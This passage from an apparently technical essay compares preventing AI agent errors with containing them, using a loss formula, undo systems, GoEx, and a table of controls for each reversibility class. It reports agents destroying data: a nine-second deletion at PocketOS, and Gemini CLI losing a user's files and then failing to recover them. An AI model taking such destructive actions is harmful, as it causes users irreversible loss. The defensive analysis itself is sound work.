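The designers of recovery tools have also tried to make as few predictions as possible. In the early 2000s, a project on recovery-oriented computing at the University of California, Berkeley, made undo for system administrators a major focus, according to USENIX's *Support Operator Trial and Error?*. The best-documented result is an email server that Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built to recover in three steps:

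1. **Rewind:** The operator returns everything on disk, including the operating system, to a point before the damage.
2. **Repair:** The operator changes whatever is necessary to keep the problem from happening again.
3. **Replay:** The software repeats what users did in the meantime, this time on the repaired system.

Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and the server throws away real mail for a day. Restoring a backup would fix the filter but lose the day's messages. With the undo tool, the operator rewinds to the previous day, corrects the filter, and lets the software redeliver all the messages. This works because the tool records each user's request, such as "delete this message", rather than the change the faulty system made in response.

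Brown and Patterson set no limits on the repair step, because a fixed list of repairs would fail on problems nobody had seen before. They also kept the undo tool separate from the email server, placing one part between the server and its users and another beneath the operating system, so that a fault in the server wouldn't spread to the tool. Replay uses the same code as normal operation, so everyday use reveals many of its bugs before an emergency.

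The method can't change what people have already seen. A message that a user read in the morning may disappear after the replay because the corrected filter rejects it, and the software has to compensate for the inconsistency. Replay is also hard to add to a system unless its users interact with it through a small set of well-defined requests.

### Judging outcomes instead of steps

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *GOEX* that people should judge the result of an AI agent's action after it has run, instead of checking each action beforehand. Seeing what code did is often much easier than reading it to predict what it will do. Checking afterwards also spares people constant requests for approval.

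One of the two safeguards in their software, GoEx, is to prepare an undo for each action where possible. For a request to an outside service, GoEx looks up the reverse request in a table. If the table has no match, a language model proposes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues admit that this guarantees nothing and describe the principle as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it covers.

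When an action can't be undone, GoEx limits the possible damage. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and gives the agent credentials for that service only. An agent asked to send a Slack message can't reach the user's bank account, but it can still send the message to the wrong person.

Patil and colleagues begin with the example of an assistant that emails something sensitive to the wrong recipient, which can't be undone. They suggest letting the agent read emails but not send them, which prevents the error but leaves the user without the help they asked for. They also accept that judging the outcome, as when tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, isn't always best. For an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

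The paper argues that outcomes are easier to judge without testing this on users. But an outcome is easy to judge only when the error is visible in it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects, even though they could run the finished code.

One of GoEx's options for databases avoids much of the disagreement. The software makes the changes inside a transaction and leaves it open until the user accepts or rejects the result. The user judges a real outcome before it takes effect, so this is prevention, as with Cordon. However, an open transaction can hold up other users. Patil and colleagues also suggest that outside services offer a "dry run", which would show the result of a request without carrying it out. Where this is available, the shop should probably use it for its most consequential actions, because it combines most of the advantages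 of both approaches.

### Where containment comes too late

The main argument for prevention is that some effects can't be reversed. If an agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger, the whole loss falls under *I*, and improving *T*, *q* or *C* doesn't reduce it.

It can also be misleading to put a dollar value on such a loss. Cook and Graham point out that the usual theory of insurance and protection deals with goods that the market can value, and that no similar theory existed for irreplaceable things, which have no perfect substitute. Someone whose private history has become public may feel that no payment could make up for it. The shop can still use the formula in such cases, but it should try a wide range of values for *I* and check whether the decision changes.

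Agents' speed is another reason to favour prevention, since no alert could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. But speed is a weaker reason than irreversibility, because a backup can restore records no matter how quickly an agent deletes them.

People are also poor at noticing errors, which makes *T* longer and less predictable than a designer might hope. This is sometimes a reason to invest in prevention, but not in more human approval, because people can be just as unreliable before an action as after it. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands. It is better to use mechanical controls at both stages, with permissions and caps before the action and automatic comparison with bank records afterwards.

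Vanlightly argues that designers should consider whether each damaging action can be undone, as well as how to prevent errors. He adds that the means of recovery often have to be in place before an error occurs, so a company that chooses containment still has to do much of the work in advance.

### When one fault defeats both controls

The loss formula multiplies the miss rate by an average loss, which assumes that errors that get past prevention are no harder to contain than other errors. This is the formula's most doubtful assumption, because the same fault can cause both prevention and containment to fail.

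An overly broad credential is the clearest example. It lets the agent delete the live data and also the backups. Let *s* be the share of missed errors that disable recovery as well, *D* the loss from each of those, and *L* the ordinary loss per error. Then

expected loss = *n* × *e* × *m* × [(1 − *s*) × *L* + *s* × *D*]

In the example with no irreversible loss, *L* is $1,500. If *D* is $200,000 and *s* is 1%, the expected loss rises from $1,650 to about $3,834. Moving the backups to an account the agent can't reach would bring the expected loss back to $1,650, if this removes the shared fault completely. That would save about $2,184, compared with about $1,917 from halving the miss rate or about $545 from halving the exposure window. Moving the backups is also likely to be cheap, so the shop should do it before buying anything else.

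A false belief can also defeat both controls. Vanlightly recounts how Gemini CLI lost a user's files by moving them to a folder that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the agent looked for the files where it thought it had put them and couldn't repair the damage, because it was still relying on the false belief that had caused the loss. He concludes that recovery should use mechanisms that don't depend on the agent. *Parallax* makes the related point about prevention that safety instructions inside a model give no protection once the model is compromised.

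Errors that escape prevention also tend to be the hardest to notice. Suppose half the missed errors are obvious and staff stop them in 12 minutes, while the other half are subtle and take 3.8 hours to stop. The average exposure window is two hours. A better classifier that blocks all the obvious errors halves the miss rate, but the average window for the remaining errors rises to 3.8 hours. The expected loss falls from $1,650 to $1,320, whereas it would have fallen to $825 if the average window had stayed at two hours.

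Brown and Patterson describe the same problem with automation in general in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*. Designers automate the routine cases and leave people the most obscure ones. People are especially prone to mistakes on those cases, more so if automation has taken away their daily practice with the system. As its preventive controls improve, the shop should therefore expect each remaining error to take longer to find. Restore drills and planted errors then matter more because they replace some of the lost practice.

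Finally, people who trust a backstop may take less care. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) uses the example of an island that floods. The government can build dikes, which make floods rarer, or stockpile food, which makes them less harmful. Higher dikes also make the stockpile easier to maintain. If floods come every other year, the island must save a full year's reserve in each dry year, but if they come every 11 years, it must save only a tenth as much in each.

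Now suppose separate departments manage the dikes and the stockpile. If food reserves are available at a fair price, the stockpile department buys enough to cover the whole loss. People are then equally well off in wet and dry years, so the dike department sees no benefit in preventing floods. It builds nothing because it overlooks the money that dikes would save on the stockpile. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard, since the government bears the cost of its own carelessness.

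A company could make the same mistake if one team manages the agent's permissions and another reverses its errors from a separate budget. This prediction comes from economic theory, not from observing people who work with AI agents, but the formula shows that even slight carelessness could matter. Halving the exposure window saves $550 when *I* is zero, but a rise in the miss rate from 11% to 16.5% would cancel that saving. When *I* is $50,000, a rise to just over 11.1% would cancel it. The shop should keep measuring its miss rate after it improves its backups, and charge the cost of each recovery to the team that sets the permissions.

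### A mix for each class of action

The five reversibility classes are a good starting point for dividing the effort, but severity can justify a different division. Routine emails shouldn't each need approval just because email is irreversible, and a restorable action still needs strong prevention if *r* is very high. The table assumes losses typical of an online shop and backups that the agent can't reach.

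| Class | Prevention | Containment | Reason for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Limit which data the agent can read | Keep a log of what it read | There is nothing to reverse, but a later action could disclose the data |
| R1, restorable | An hourly cap and no routine approval | Most of the effort: saved versions, alerts and restore drills | *I* is near zero, so frequent false blocks can easily cost more than the errors |
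| R2, compensable | A budget for each action and for the total, with approval above it | A tested offsetting action for each tool, and daily comparison with outside records | Each error has a predictable cost, so a budget limits the total loss |
| R3, hard to recover | Narrow permissions and a person's approval | A named contact who can restore the system, with a deputy | Recovery may work, but its cost and duration depend on other people |
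| R4, irreversible | Most of the effort: remove the permission, redesign the tool so that someone can undo its effect, or require approval; use a strict classifier for routine emails | A quick way to stop repetitions, and messages to the people affected | *I* makes up most of the loss, and containment can only keep it from growing |
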